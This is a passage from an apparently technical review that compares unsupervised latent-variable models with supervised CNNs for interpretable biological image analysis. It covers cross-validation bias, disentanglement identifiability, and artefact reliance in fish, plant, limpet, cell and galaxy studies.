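Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that such a step can bias the estimated performance considerably even if it ignores the labels, which researchers often assume makes it safe. The bias can go in either direction, and its size depends on the details of the problem. He studied simpler steps than a GP-LVM, such as rescaling features or keeping those with the highest variance, and called for more research on data with few samples and many dimensions. The fish data fit that description, with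 209 photographs of 50,176 pixels each.

Courtenay objects to aligning all the landmarks together for a similar reason. He recommends aligning the training specimens first and then fitting each test specimen to that fixed reference. He also warns that a classification score may not reveal the problem, because it can stay high as long as the classes remain separable. With a GP-LVM, the equivalent procedure would be to fit the model to the training fish, fix the mapping, and then search for each test fish's code. In the fish study's ten-by-ten scheme, this would require 100 fits with up to 100 dimensions each, and a person would have to inspect them all. Setting aside a single test set at the start would be more practical.

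One defence is that the team wanted to describe these 209 fish, not build a tool to identify new ones. That defence applies to the maps of where the fish differ, but not to the accuracies, which the team reported as unbiased estimates of performance on new data.

### Maps that answer different questions

The team judged the CNN by LRP maps, which each explain one decision, and the latent code by variance maps, which each cover the whole data set. This makes rare artefacts easier to find in the CNN. Suppose a pin darkens a pixel from 1 to 0 in a tenth of the photographs. Even if a single dimension captured this perfectly, the variance at that pixel would be $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, whereas a pixel at the edge of the body that is dark in half the photographs and light in the rest has a variance of 0.25. If the pin's position also changes from fish to fish, its variance is spread over many pixels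 and perhaps over several dimensions, but the pin can still be the brightest spot on the LRP map for a single pinned fish.

Wöber and colleagues regard the broader view as an advantage of latent-variable models. It does help in finding out what varies across a whole collection, but it is less suited to deciding which model uses more artefacts.

An autoencoder's variance map is also limited because it shows what the decoder draws, while the classifier receives codes from the encoder. If the encoder raised a "leaf spread" value whenever a weed appeared at the edge of the picture, the decoder might still draw only a wider leaf, and the map would not reveal the weed's influence. The plant study's statement that "we can be sure" the models use no unexplainable features therefore goes beyond what the maps can show. The team was already using LRP and could have applied it to the encoder, which was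 a VGG16 like the CNN, starting from one entry of the code instead of a class score. A GP-LVM has no encoder, but covering part of a photograph and searching for its code again would provide a similar check.

### The classifier on top of the code

The support vector machine in the plant study used a radial kernel, so its score for a picture with code $z$ has the form

$$f(z) = c + \sum_n a_n \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert z - z_n \rVert^2\right)$$

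Here $z_n$ are the codes of training pictures, $a_n$ their learned weights, $\gamma$ a positive constant that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $c$ a constant. The score adds up the picture's similarity to training pictures of plants and subtracts its similarity to training pictures of background. The effect of each dimension depends on the values of all the others, so a larger leaf spread might raise one picture's score and lower another's. The team explained the CNN's decision for each test plant in its best run, but none of the support vector machine's decisions.

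The fish study also ranked the dimensions by their weight in each classifier. A weight shows how sensitive the classifier is to a dimension, but not which way the dimension pushes the prediction or how it interacts with other dimensions.

If every latent dimension describes only the plant, a classifier that takes those dimensions as input cannot use a pin or a stone, however complex it is. That condition did not hold in the plant study, where some dimensions described soil. A linear classifier would have made it easier to see how the dimensions were combined, and removing one dimension at a time would have shown how much the soil contributed to the predictions.

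### Three pictures out of 112

The case against the plant CNN rests on the 2.7% of LRP maps that marked parts of neighbouring plants. The 112 pictures came from the CNN's most successful run on each crop, so they were not a random sample. Even if they were, so few cases would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 7.6%.

Wöber and colleagues suggested that such regions may explain the CNN's significantly higher accuracy, but their effect was probably too small. One test group for carrot contained about 140 pictures, including background pictures. If removing the neighbouring plants had made the CNN misclassify both suspect carrot pictures, its accuracy in that group would have fallen by about 1.4 percentage points, while its average lead on carrot was about six points. This calculation leaves out the background pictures, whose maps the team did not examine, so artefacts in them could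 also have contributed to the lead.

If the neighbouring plant was also a carrot, the marked pixels showing its leaves are reasonable evidence that the picture belongs in the carrot class.

The team argued that any such case, however rare, shows that the network's internal description of the plant is faulty. A scientist who wants to learn about leaf shape from the model has reason to worry about that. But the same standard would count against the GP-LVM, since some of its dimensions responded to soil and the classifier received them for every picture.

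### What a fair design would look like

A comparison that isolates the effect of labels would start by training each type of model on two versions of the same photographs, original and masked, with the same software drawing all the masks. This would supply the result missing from the fish study and show how much accuracy each model loses without the background.

Both models should also share a backbone, its starting weights and the same augmented training images. One could train a VGG16 encoder with a 14-dimensional code in two ways, once with a decoder to reconstruct the image and once with a softmax layer to predict the class. One would then train the same simple classifier on each code. A second pair of models with random starting weights would show what ImageNet pretraining had contributed. Every step that depends on the data, including the choice of dimensions, would use only the training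 images.

A fair comparison of explanations should use the same method to trace the code back to the pixels in both encoders, for the same test images. Raters who do not know which model produced a map would judge whether it marks anatomy or an artefact, and report how many maps they rejected.

The test images should come from a new site, or at least from a different day and photographer. The fish are labelled by lake, so this would mean a second visit to every lake. Using a different surface and different pins would break the link between lake and photography without changing the populations. If accuracy held up on the new images, it would be hard to attribute to dirt or pins.

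The last step is to delete each suspect region $R$ and measure the change in the probability of the predicted class $k$:

$$\Delta_R = p_k(x) - p_k(x_{\setminus R})$$

Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the picture with the region filled in to match its surroundings. The filling may also change the prediction, so one also needs to measure the effect of filling in an equally large patch of ordinary background. If the probability of "Tana" falls from 0.95 to 0.40 without the pin but only to 0.93 without the background patch, the pin clearly affected the prediction. If the probability stays near 0.95 in both cases, the fish alone was enough, even if the saliency map marked the pin. Pasting the pin onto fish from another lake would test whether adding it raises the probability of "Tana".

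If learning without labels gives more interpretable features, then before any dimensions are removed, the encoder trained on reconstruction should have fewer suspect maps and smaller changes after deletion than the one trained on labels.

### Limpets: a CNN with stronger controls

*Genes, shells, and AI*, published online in December 2025 by Hollister, Paz-García and colleagues, shows what a supervised CNN can do with more careful photography and follow-up. The team studied four species of limpet, sea snails with cone-shaped shells, from the coasts of California and Baja California. Each species has a northern and a southern genetic group, and nobody had reported a visible difference between the two groups. The team photographed 2,667 shells from above and below on a black background, with the same camera, distance and lighting. They used VGG16 with ImageNet weights, as in the fish and plant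 studies.

They trained each classifier 100 times. Every run drew 120 training images and 30 validation images per group at random and tested the network on others, including a balanced set of 20 per group. To keep one beach from dominating, they capped the number of shells that any location could contribute to training. They measured performance with the F1-score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of shells assigned to a group that belong there) and recall $R$ (the share of the group's shells that the network finds):

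$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing between two equal groups gives about 0.5. The highest median was 0.963, for *Lottia strigatella* seen from above. *Fissurella volcano* seen from below reached 0.925, but *Lottia gigantea* seen from above scored only 0.575.

As a control, the team trained the same network on two artificial groups, each half northern and half southern shells. The median scores fell to about 0.5. Hollister and colleagues took this to confirm that the original networks relied on real differences between the genetic groups and not on imaging differences or batch effects. The control rules out chance, but it can't rule out imaging differences or batch effects. If the northern shells had all been imaged under slightly warmer light, a network could have separated north from south by the light alone. In the mixed groups, half the shells in each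 group would have had the warmer light, so the light would have been no help and the score would also have dropped to about 0.5.

Other results in the study are better evidence against such artefacts. The low score for *L. gigantea*, photographed in the same way, suggests that the photography alone did not make north and south easy to tell apart. *L. strigatella* had the highest score, and all its shells came from fieldwork, so differences between museum and field specimens can't explain that score. But the random splits put shells from the same locations in both the training and test sets, and the team did not test the network on shells from a location left out of training.

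The analysis after the classification was the most useful for interpretability. For *F. volcano*, the saliency maps consistently highlighted the keyhole, an opening at the top of the shell. The team traced the keyholes with segmentation software and measured their shape in five ways. All five measurements differed significantly between north and south, and northern keyholes were 12% narrower on average. The same contrast appeared at each location, so a single photographic session is unlikely to explain it. When the network received only the keyhole and a small margin around it, its median score was about 0.70, so the keyhole was informative but not the only cue. The study doesn't report a test with the keyhole covered and the rest of the shell visible.

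For *Lottia conus*, the maps highlighted the tips of the shell's ridges, and northern shells had more irregular, more deeply indented outlines. A CNN trained on labels thus led biologists to two features they could name and measure, though the team does not know whether genes or the environment produced them. The study did not include an unsupervised model, so it can't show which approach would have found more.

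A network can be accurate without its explanations being clear. *L. strigatella* had the highest score of any species, but its maps were diffuse and picked out no single structure. Northern and southern shells differed in some outline measurements, but Hollister and colleagues suspect that the network also used colour or surface pattern, which they had not measured.

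## Does learning without labels guarantee meaningful features?

The GP-LVM in the fish study was trained without labels, yet some of its dimensions responded to the background until a person removed them. Better photography would have helped, but images alone cannot determine what the dimensions of a code should represent. Training a model to reconstruct images also encourages it to encode whatever changes the most pixels.

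A code is disentangled if each dimension tracks one factor of variation in the images, such as the spread of a leaf or the brightness of the soil. With such a code, a biologist could remove an artefact like soil brightness by dropping its dimension, without losing any information about the leaf. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from images alone.

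### Two models, the same pictures

Suppose that carrot pictures really do come from two independent factors, leaf spread $z_1$ and soil brightness $z_2$. Each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a decoder $g$ turns the pair into a picture. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The point (1, 0), a well-spread leaf on average soil, becomes (0.71, 0.71). A second decoder can undo the rotation before it draws anything:

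$$g'(z_1', z_2') = g\left(\frac{z_1' + z_2'}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{z_2' - z_1'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

It therefore draws the same picture from (0.71, 0.71) as the first decoder draws from (1, 0).

The new codes also have the same distribution as the old ones. The joint density of two independent standard normal variables is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right)$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged and does not stretch or shrink areas, so $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are again independent standard normal variables. Both models therefore produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. But raising $z_1'$ by 1 raises leaf spread by 0.71 and lowers soil brightness by 0.71. A botanist who inspected $z_1'$ would see leaf and soil change together, and no number of further photographs could show which model was right.

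The theorem extends this to any number of dimensions above one and to any prior density that is a product of separate densities, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For every such prior, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ that leave the distribution of the codes unchanged while every new dimension depends on every old one:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere}$$

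To prove this for other distributions, Locatello and colleagues convert each factor to a standard normal variable, rotate or reflect the result, and convert back. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) on the normal scale, (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.76) after converting back.

This ambiguity is worse than label switching, which changes only the order of the dimensions. It resembles the way a classifier's last-layer features can be mixed without changing its loss. A VAE's prior rules out most such mixtures, because they would change the distribution of the codes, but still leaves infinitely many. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues point out that unlimited data would not help, whereas a simple supervised method such as nearest neighbours converges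 on the right answer as the data grow.

### What 12,000 models showed

The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary images and models. But real images have structure, and training methods may happen to lead to the right solution, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. They used six variants of the VAE and seven sets of pictures of simple objects with known true factors. They trained each variant on each set with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random starting points, which gave more than 12,000 models. They measured disentanglement with six scores.

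The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. The variant and the strength of the penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Because of this randomness, a run with poor settings in many cases scored higher than one with good settings.

All six scores require the true factors, which a biologist with photographs of tilapia does not have. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for a way to recognise good runs without knowing the factors. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO showed no clear relation to disentanglement. When the researchers took the settings that scored best on one image dataset and applied them to another, the settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials, even with the same score on both datasets.

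A biologist can still look at traversals from several runs and keep the run whose dimensions make sense, but the biologist then supplies the supervision that the model lacked. In the fish study, the team similarly selected dimensions by eye, so the meaning of the selected features comes partly from the team's knowledge of fish.

The variants are designed to make the dimensions uncorrelated, and this mostly worked for codes sampled from the encoder's distribution. But researchers usually give a classifier the means of that distribution instead, and for most variants the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. Dropping the soil dimension may therefore leave information about soil in the other dimensions.

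*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. It also found that a code can count as disentangled by one score but not by another. Most of the pictures in both studies were artificial and very simple, so the experiments do not show how often a VAE would separate the traits of a real fish.

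### Why training prefers some codes

Most VAE variants try to improve disentanglement by changing the KL term. The β-VAE described earlier maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Averaged over all images, the KL term splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\right] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\right)$$

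Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, and $I(x;z)$ measures how much information the code contains about the picture. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero only if the code's dimensions are independent. The last sum compares each dimension's distribution with its prior.

A β-VAE penalises all three, including the information in the code. This helps to explain why the β-VAE that Lang and colleagues trained on faces reconstructed them badly and kept at most one informative dimension. The β-TCVAE keeps the ordinary ELBO and subtracts only an extra multiple of the total correlation:

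$$\text{ELBO} - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

FactorVAE, another variant, has the same penalty but estimates it differently.

Penalising dependence cannot distinguish the two codes in the rotation example, since both have a total correlation of zero, and in other cases it can favour the wrong code. Suppose that body depth and background darkness, from the earlier fish example, are jointly normal with a correlation of $r = 0.8$. A code with one dimension for each has a total correlation of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2)$, or about 0.51. The two principal components, which both mix body and background, have a total correlation of zero. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards the mixtures whenever an artefact and a trait are correlated in the photographs.

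VAEs do often separate factors in simple pictures, so something else must cause the separation. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced it to a simplification in the encoder. A standard encoder outputs a separate standard deviation for each dimension and cannot represent correlations between their uncertainties.

Suppose, for example, that a picture determines soil brightness to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and leaf spread to within 0.5. In the original code, the two uncertainties are independent. After the 45-degree rotation, each new dimension has a variance of $(0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13$, and their covariance is $(0.25 - 0.01)/2 = 0.12$, a correlation of 0.92. The encoder cannot represent this correlation. If the uncertainties are Gaussian, its best approximation lowers the ELBO by about 0.96 for that picture, so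 training favors the unrotated code. If both standard deviations were 0.1, the rotated uncertainties would also be uncorrelated, and the two codes would be equally good.

The encoder's simplification therefore tends to make the decoder locally orthogonal. If $g_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, this means that for any two dimensions

$$\sum_p \frac{\partial g_p}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial g_p}{\partial z_j} = 0$$

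Principal component analysis also chooses orthogonal directions, which explains the title of the 2018 paper. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) adds that the model separates factors by how much reconstruction variance each causes. For example, moving a shape across the picture usually changes more pixels than resizing it.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested this explanation by giving a β-VAE a more flexible encoder that can represent correlated uncertainties, without changing the objective or the rest of the training. The table shows averages over ten runs on two sets of computer-drawn shapes. DCI disentanglement is high if each dimension helps predict only one factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) is high if one dimension contains much more information about a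 factor than any other dimension does.

| Pictures | Score | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | β-VAE, flexible encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DCI | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| dSprites | MIG | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 3DShapes | DCI | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 3DShapes | MIG | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The flexible encoder can match the prior better, so it should have improved the scores if independence were enough, but it lowered all of them. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports a similar pattern on dSprites, where disentanglement rose with β for standard encoders but not for encoders that can represent correlations. The models therefore do favor some codes, but this tendency is based on pixels. The scores compare a code with known factors and do not test whether people understand its dimensions.

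In a GP-LVM, unequal relevance weights $w_j$ single out certain axes, though the weights reflect pixel variation rather than biology. Rotating the codes changes the kernel when the weights are unequal. If they were all equal, the kernel would depend only on the distance between two codes, and a rotation would change nothing.

### When the images do determine the factors

A model is identifiable if the data determine its latent variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order and scale. Simon and colleagues proved that, under some technical assumptions, the factors are identifiable if they act on the pixels orthogonally, in the sense of the formula above, and meet one of two further conditions. Either the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, or each factor has a limited range and every combination of values can occur, even if some are rare.

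They tested this on artificial data with three, six or nine factors that met the conditions. They trained 720 normalizing flows, with and without a penalty for non-orthogonal effects. These are generative networks that can also run backwards, from data to code. The unpenalised models fitted the data just as well but consistently failed to recover the factors, while the penalised ones often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were correlated.

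Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the two results are compatible. The 2019 theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, and the 2026 theorem supplies one. The restriction to at most one Gaussian factor also excludes the rotation example.

A given set of photographs may not meet the assumptions. In the earlier example, the effects of moving and widening a bright leaf can be orthogonal. Moving the leaf darkens one edge and brightens the other, while widening it brightens both. If the changes have equal size, their products at the two edges are −1 and +1, which add up to zero. But stronger light brightens every pixel, including those at both edges, so its effect is not orthogonal to that of widening, and an orthogonal model cannot give each its own dimension. And if a team photographed every deep-bodied fish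 on a dark surface, no photograph would show a deep-bodied fish on a light surface.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) also derives identifiability from how factors act on pixels. In the simplest case, no two factors change the same pixel. A looser condition allows for shadows and partly hidden objects, as long as no factor's pixels lie entirely within another's. This version needs further technical assumptions. A change in lighting that affects the whole photograph violates both conditions.

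Removing artefacts may not require full identifiability. Recovering every latent variable is ill-posed without additional information, so *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) examines what one can still recover. If one compares two groups of observed variables, such as the pixels of the fish and those of the background, the latent variables that influence only one group can be kept from mixing with those that influence both. This could help a biologist, who may not need a separate dimension for every trait.

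Researchers can also supply side information. Matthes and colleagues list several kinds used in earlier work, including the order of images in time, several views of the same object and deliberate interventions. For the tilapia, a team could photograph each fish twice, on different surfaces and with different pins, which would help the model encode the fish separately from the surface.

Class labels can serve the same purpose. In *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) assume that some factors depend on the class and are independent of each other within each class, while other factors do not depend on the class. Suppose leaf spread and soil brightness both have a variance of 1 among background pictures, but variances of 1 and 4 among carrot pictures. The rotated dimensions are then uncorrelated for background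 pictures but have a covariance of −1.5 for carrot pictures, which violates the assumption of independence within each class and so rules out the rotation.

Taeb and colleagues proved that, with unlimited noise-free data and the right number of dimensions, their model recovers the class-dependent factors up to order and scale. During training, an additional encoder in the model receives the labels. A VAE with a classifier attached to its code has no such guarantee, because it can mix the factors and still predict just as well. Labels can therefore make features easier to identify. But their model would not remove pins from the fish code. If pins were more common at one lake than at others, they would depend on the class and so be among the factors to recover.

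### What reconstruction rewards

Even a model that separates its factors perfectly has to ignore some of them, since the code is short. The training objective determines which ones it keeps. Take a 64 × 64 picture in which slightly stronger light raises every pixel by 0.05. A model that ignores the light has an additional squared error of

$$4{,}096 \times 0.05^2 = 10.24$$

Now suppose that two varieties of a plant differ only in their leaf veins, which change 20 pixels by 0.2. Ignoring the veins adds only

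$$20 \times 0.2^2 = 0.8$$

An autoencoder that can encode only the light or the veins therefore reduces its error almost 13 times as much by encoding the light, although a botanist would care only about the veins.

The KL term in a VAE's loss also adds a penalty for each dimension used. If the decoder assumes a variance of 1 for each pixel, the reconstruction term includes half the squared error, so encoding the light reduces that term by 5.12 and encoding the veins reduces it by 0.4. As calculated earlier, a dimension that places a picture at $\mu = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ adds a penalty of about 3.8, so for this picture only encoding the light would lower the total loss. Assuming a pixel variance of 0.1 makes both reductions ten times larger, and the veins become just worth encoding, with a reduction of 4. But encoding soil texture or sensor noise that changes the pixels by the same amount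 would reduce the reconstruction term just as much.

A supervised classifier, by contrast, is trained to predict labels. If the veins predict the variety and the light does not, this training leads the network to use the veins, however few pixels they cover.

Preprocessing can remove some irrelevant variation. The plant study's formula $2G - R - B$ cancels any shift that is equal in all three colours, but differences in position, soil texture and neighbouring plants remain. Minimising squared error can also lead a model to encode biological traits. For example, body depth changes many pixels along the outline of a fish, so encoding it reduces the reconstruction error.

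### Cells sorted by their angle

The largest source of variation in a set of images can be irrelevant, as it was in one set of microscope pictures of single cells. In *A multi-encoder variational autoencoder controls multiple transformational features in single-cell image analysis* (2022), Ternes, Dane and colleagues trained a standard VAE on 15,898 pictures of human breast cells stained for a growth-factor receptor. Some of the cells had received a combination of two growth factors, and the others were controls. Moving along the main direction of variation in the code rotated the decoded cells. The code did not separate the two treatments, and a β-VAE was not much better.

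Their solution, the multi-encoder VAE, has one encoder for each kind of variation that the model should ignore, such as rotation, orientation (which side of the cell is heavier) or size and shape. Before training, software produces a standardised version $x'$ of each picture, for instance with the long axis of the cell always pointing the same way. Encoder $i$ receives a copy $T_i(x')$ with a random change of its own kind, such as a random rotation. The model multiplies the codes from all $n$ encoders entry by entry, and a single decoder has to rebuild the standardised picture from the product. Training minimises, in essence,

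$$\text{reconstruction error}(x', \hat{x}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_i\left(z_i\,|\,T_i(x')\right)\,\|\,p(z_i)\right)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the decoder's output. The angle of the input is random and the angle of the target is fixed, so encoding the angle does not reduce the error.

Ternes and colleagues then used 73,134 cells with 23 stains from six treatment groups. They sorted the codes into 12 clusters and measured how well each cluster matched a single treatment. The mean purity was 0.04 for the standard VAE and 0.59 for the multi-encoder VAE. (These cannot be plain shares of the commonest treatment in a cluster, which would never fall below one in six.)

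The new code also led to a feature people can name. In the experiment with two treatments, the receptor lay mainly along the membrane in control cells and near the nucleus in treated ones. The researchers turned this difference into a simple measurement of how the stain's brightness changes from the centre of the cell to the edge. It separated the groups better than average brightness or cell size did, though not as well as the full code.

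The method works only for irrelevant variation that researchers know about and can imitate with software. Researchers must also decide what is irrelevant. Ternes and colleagues left size and shape alone in a second data set, of skin and breast cancer tissue, because they considered both biologically important there. Random changes of brightness in the plant pictures would be easy to imitate, but the pins in the fish pictures would be harder because the decoder's target would have to be a version of each picture with the pin removed.

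*Addressing persistent challenges in digital image analysis of cancer tissue* (Prabhakaran, Yapp and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison from a hackathon. Uninformative features confounded most of the VAEs, but not the multi-encoder model. This is not independent confirmation, because two of the model's developers also co-wrote the report, and the participants used the same kind of cells and the same treatments. Prabhakaran and colleagues still describe finding informative features without prior knowledge as an open challenge.

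### Clever Hans without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for reliance on artefacts in widely used networks that learn features without class labels. These networks have no decoder, so a researcher cannot run a traversal. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why a network treats two pictures as similar. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is entry $k$ of the features for picture $x$, the similarity of two pictures is $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, traces each entry back to the pixels of both pictures with LRP and combines the resulting maps:

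$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}\left(\Phi_k(x)\right) \otimes \text{LRP}\left(\Phi_k(x')\right)$$

The product $\otimes$ pairs every region of one picture with every region of the other, so the result shows which pairs of regions made the pictures similar.

The network PubMedCLIP based the similarity between chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19 partly on text printed on the scans. A classifier trained on its features had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but in the more varied of its two data sources it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative scans (ten of only 25). These errors are hard to attribute to the unsupervised network alone, because the classifier learned from labels and could gain from recognising the source of a scan, as the other source contained no positive scans.

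The tests on ordinary photographs are more informative because they include a supervised network with the same architecture. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar features to two altered crops of the same photograph. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, so it does get a kind of human description. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's features to distinguish 8 kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish. They then tested the truck classifiers on pictures that all had a logo added, and the fish classifiers on pictures that all contained people, rebalanced so that the presence of a person no longer predicted the species. The table gives accuracy in percent.

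| Network | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |

Barlow Twins lost 7.5 percentage points on the fish, while the supervised network lost only 2. In the examined fish pictures, BiLRP showed that the other three networks all responded to the people and not to the fish. The logo misled only CLIP. The supervised network had presumably learned from ImageNet labels for these classes, which would give it an advantage. Still, the results clearly contradict the idea that avoiding labels protects a model from artefacts.

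Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the training objectives than to the data. Two crops of a photograph of an angler often both contain part of the person in the middle, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops without using the fish. CLIP benefits from reading text because text often helps identify the right caption. When the researchers removed the feature maps that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, so inspecting features and discarding bad ones can work in these networks too.

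A different artefact affected a simple detector of manufacturing faults. The detector compares a new picture with pictures of intact products by squared pixel distance, the same measure that many autoencoders minimise. The fault itself contributed most of the distance, but fine noise across the background also contributed. When a better method of shrinking the pictures removed this noise, the distances fell and the detector missed 26% of faults, up from 4%. Blurring the pictures first largely solved the problem. In an earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), every detector tested was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

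None of these networks is a latent-variable model, so the results are better evidence about learning without labels in general than about the GP-LVM or the VAE. The fish and cell studies are more direct evidence about those two models.

### Galaxies and ghost images

Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, found an apparent advantage for learning without labels in images from the Euclid space telescope. Their supervised model was a CNN trained on about a million galaxies described by volunteers, then on 170,000 Euclid galaxies with descriptions from the Galaxy Zoo project. Their self-supervised model was a masked autoencoder, trained on three million Euclid images to fill in the hidden 90% of each image. In an informal survey, professional astronomers could not do this as well as the model.

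Wu and Walmsley then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's internal activations and took the 64 features that were active most often. For each feature, they computed the rank correlation with every Galaxy Zoo label and kept the largest absolute value. They did the same for principal components of the activations. The table shows the averages, where 1 would mean that every feature perfectly matched some label.

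| Features | Supervised CNN | Self-supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 64, sparse autoencoder | 0.296 | 0.523 |
| Top 64, principal components | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| Top 5, sparse autoencoder | 0.402 | 0.589 |
| Top 5, principal components | 0.618 | 0.455 |

The result is surprising because the CNN was trained on Galaxy Zoo labels and the self-supervised model was not. But most of the labels that the self-supervised features matched strongly describe image problems or artefacts, such as saturated stars and "ghosts" (reflections inside the telescope). Wu and Walmsley suspect that the model encodes these because they take many forms and cover many pixels, so a good reconstruction depends on them. This is the same explanation as for the light and the leaf veins.

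They also suggest that training on labels may concentrate the information about the main classes in a few directions, which would fit the high score of the CNN's top five principal components and the low score of its top 64. The models also differed in architecture and in the number and choice of training pictures, so the gap between 0.523 and 0.296 does not measure the effect of labels alone.

The sparse autoencoder also found features in the CNN that Galaxy Zoo has no label for, such as dust lanes in disc galaxies seen from the side. These features do not raise the correlation score, although they may be the most useful to an astronomer. A feature that tracks ghosts scores well and is easy to name, but it mainly helps someone find the affected pictures or leave the feature out. Wu and Walmsley repeated the comparison without the labels for the most basic question, whether a galaxy is smooth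 or has visible structure, and the gap remained. They did not report a comparison without the artefact labels, which would have shown how well each model's features match the properties of the galaxies themselves.

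## How much accuracy does an inspectable code cost?

To measure the loss in accuracy, researchers have to train a classifier on the code and a supervised network on the same labelled images, then test both on the same held-out images. In their plant study, Wöber and colleagues hypothesised that the unsupervised approach would perform about as well as a CNN, and found accuracy gaps of about two percentage points for beet and six for carrot. Few other studies report both accuracies, and some of those compare the code with something other than a supervised CNN.

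### Two stages of cell division

Soelistyo and Lowe (2024) make the most complete comparison in *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning*. They asked what distinguishes a cell in interphase, the long period between divisions, from one in metaphase, when the chromosomes line up across the middle of the cell. Biologists already know that chromatin, the material of the chromosomes, is spread out in interphase and forms a compact bar in metaphase, so the team could check the models against this answer. The 64 × 64 pixel pictures show fluorescent chromatin in dog kidney cells, often with neighbouring cells in view. The team had 4,092 pictures of interphase and 3,929 of metaphase, and kept a tenth of them for testing.

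They first trained a β-TCVAE, the VAE variant that penalises dependence between dimensions, on about 2.1 million pictures without labels. Its code had 32 dimensions. In traversals, four of these changed the size or shape of the central nucleus, two moved it, and sixteen changed the neighbouring cells. The other ten had no visible effect.

The team then trained three kinds of classifier on the code, and a CNN on the pixels for comparison. The table gives averages over ten models of each kind. It includes only the weights of the final classifier, not those of the layers that compute its inputs.

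| Input | Classifier | Weights | Accuracy (%) | Errors in 800 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | CNN | 1,040 | 99.7 | 2 |
| Code | Dense network | 1,040 | 99.0 | 8 |
| Code | Sparse network | 23 | 97.0 | 24 |
| Code | Formula | – | 97.4 | 21 |

The sparse network started with the same connections as the dense one. After 20 passes through the training pictures, the software repeatedly deleted the weakest connections and restored deleted ones where the gradient was largest. All ten sparse networks ended up using exactly the four dimensions for the size and shape of the central nucleus, although the team had not specified these dimensions in the software. The first 20 passes mattered, because when the team deleted connections at random from the start, the set of inputs used varied from run to run.

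Soelistyo and Lowe report that the sparse networks and the formulas kept about 98% of the accuracy of the dense network on the same code. The share is almost the same when measured against the CNN. However, the formulas made about nine times as many errors as the CNN, a difference that the ratio obscures because both accuracies are near 100%. The CNN and the dense network differ in accuracy by about six pictures, a gap small enough to depend on which pictures happened to be in the test set.

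### Reading a formula

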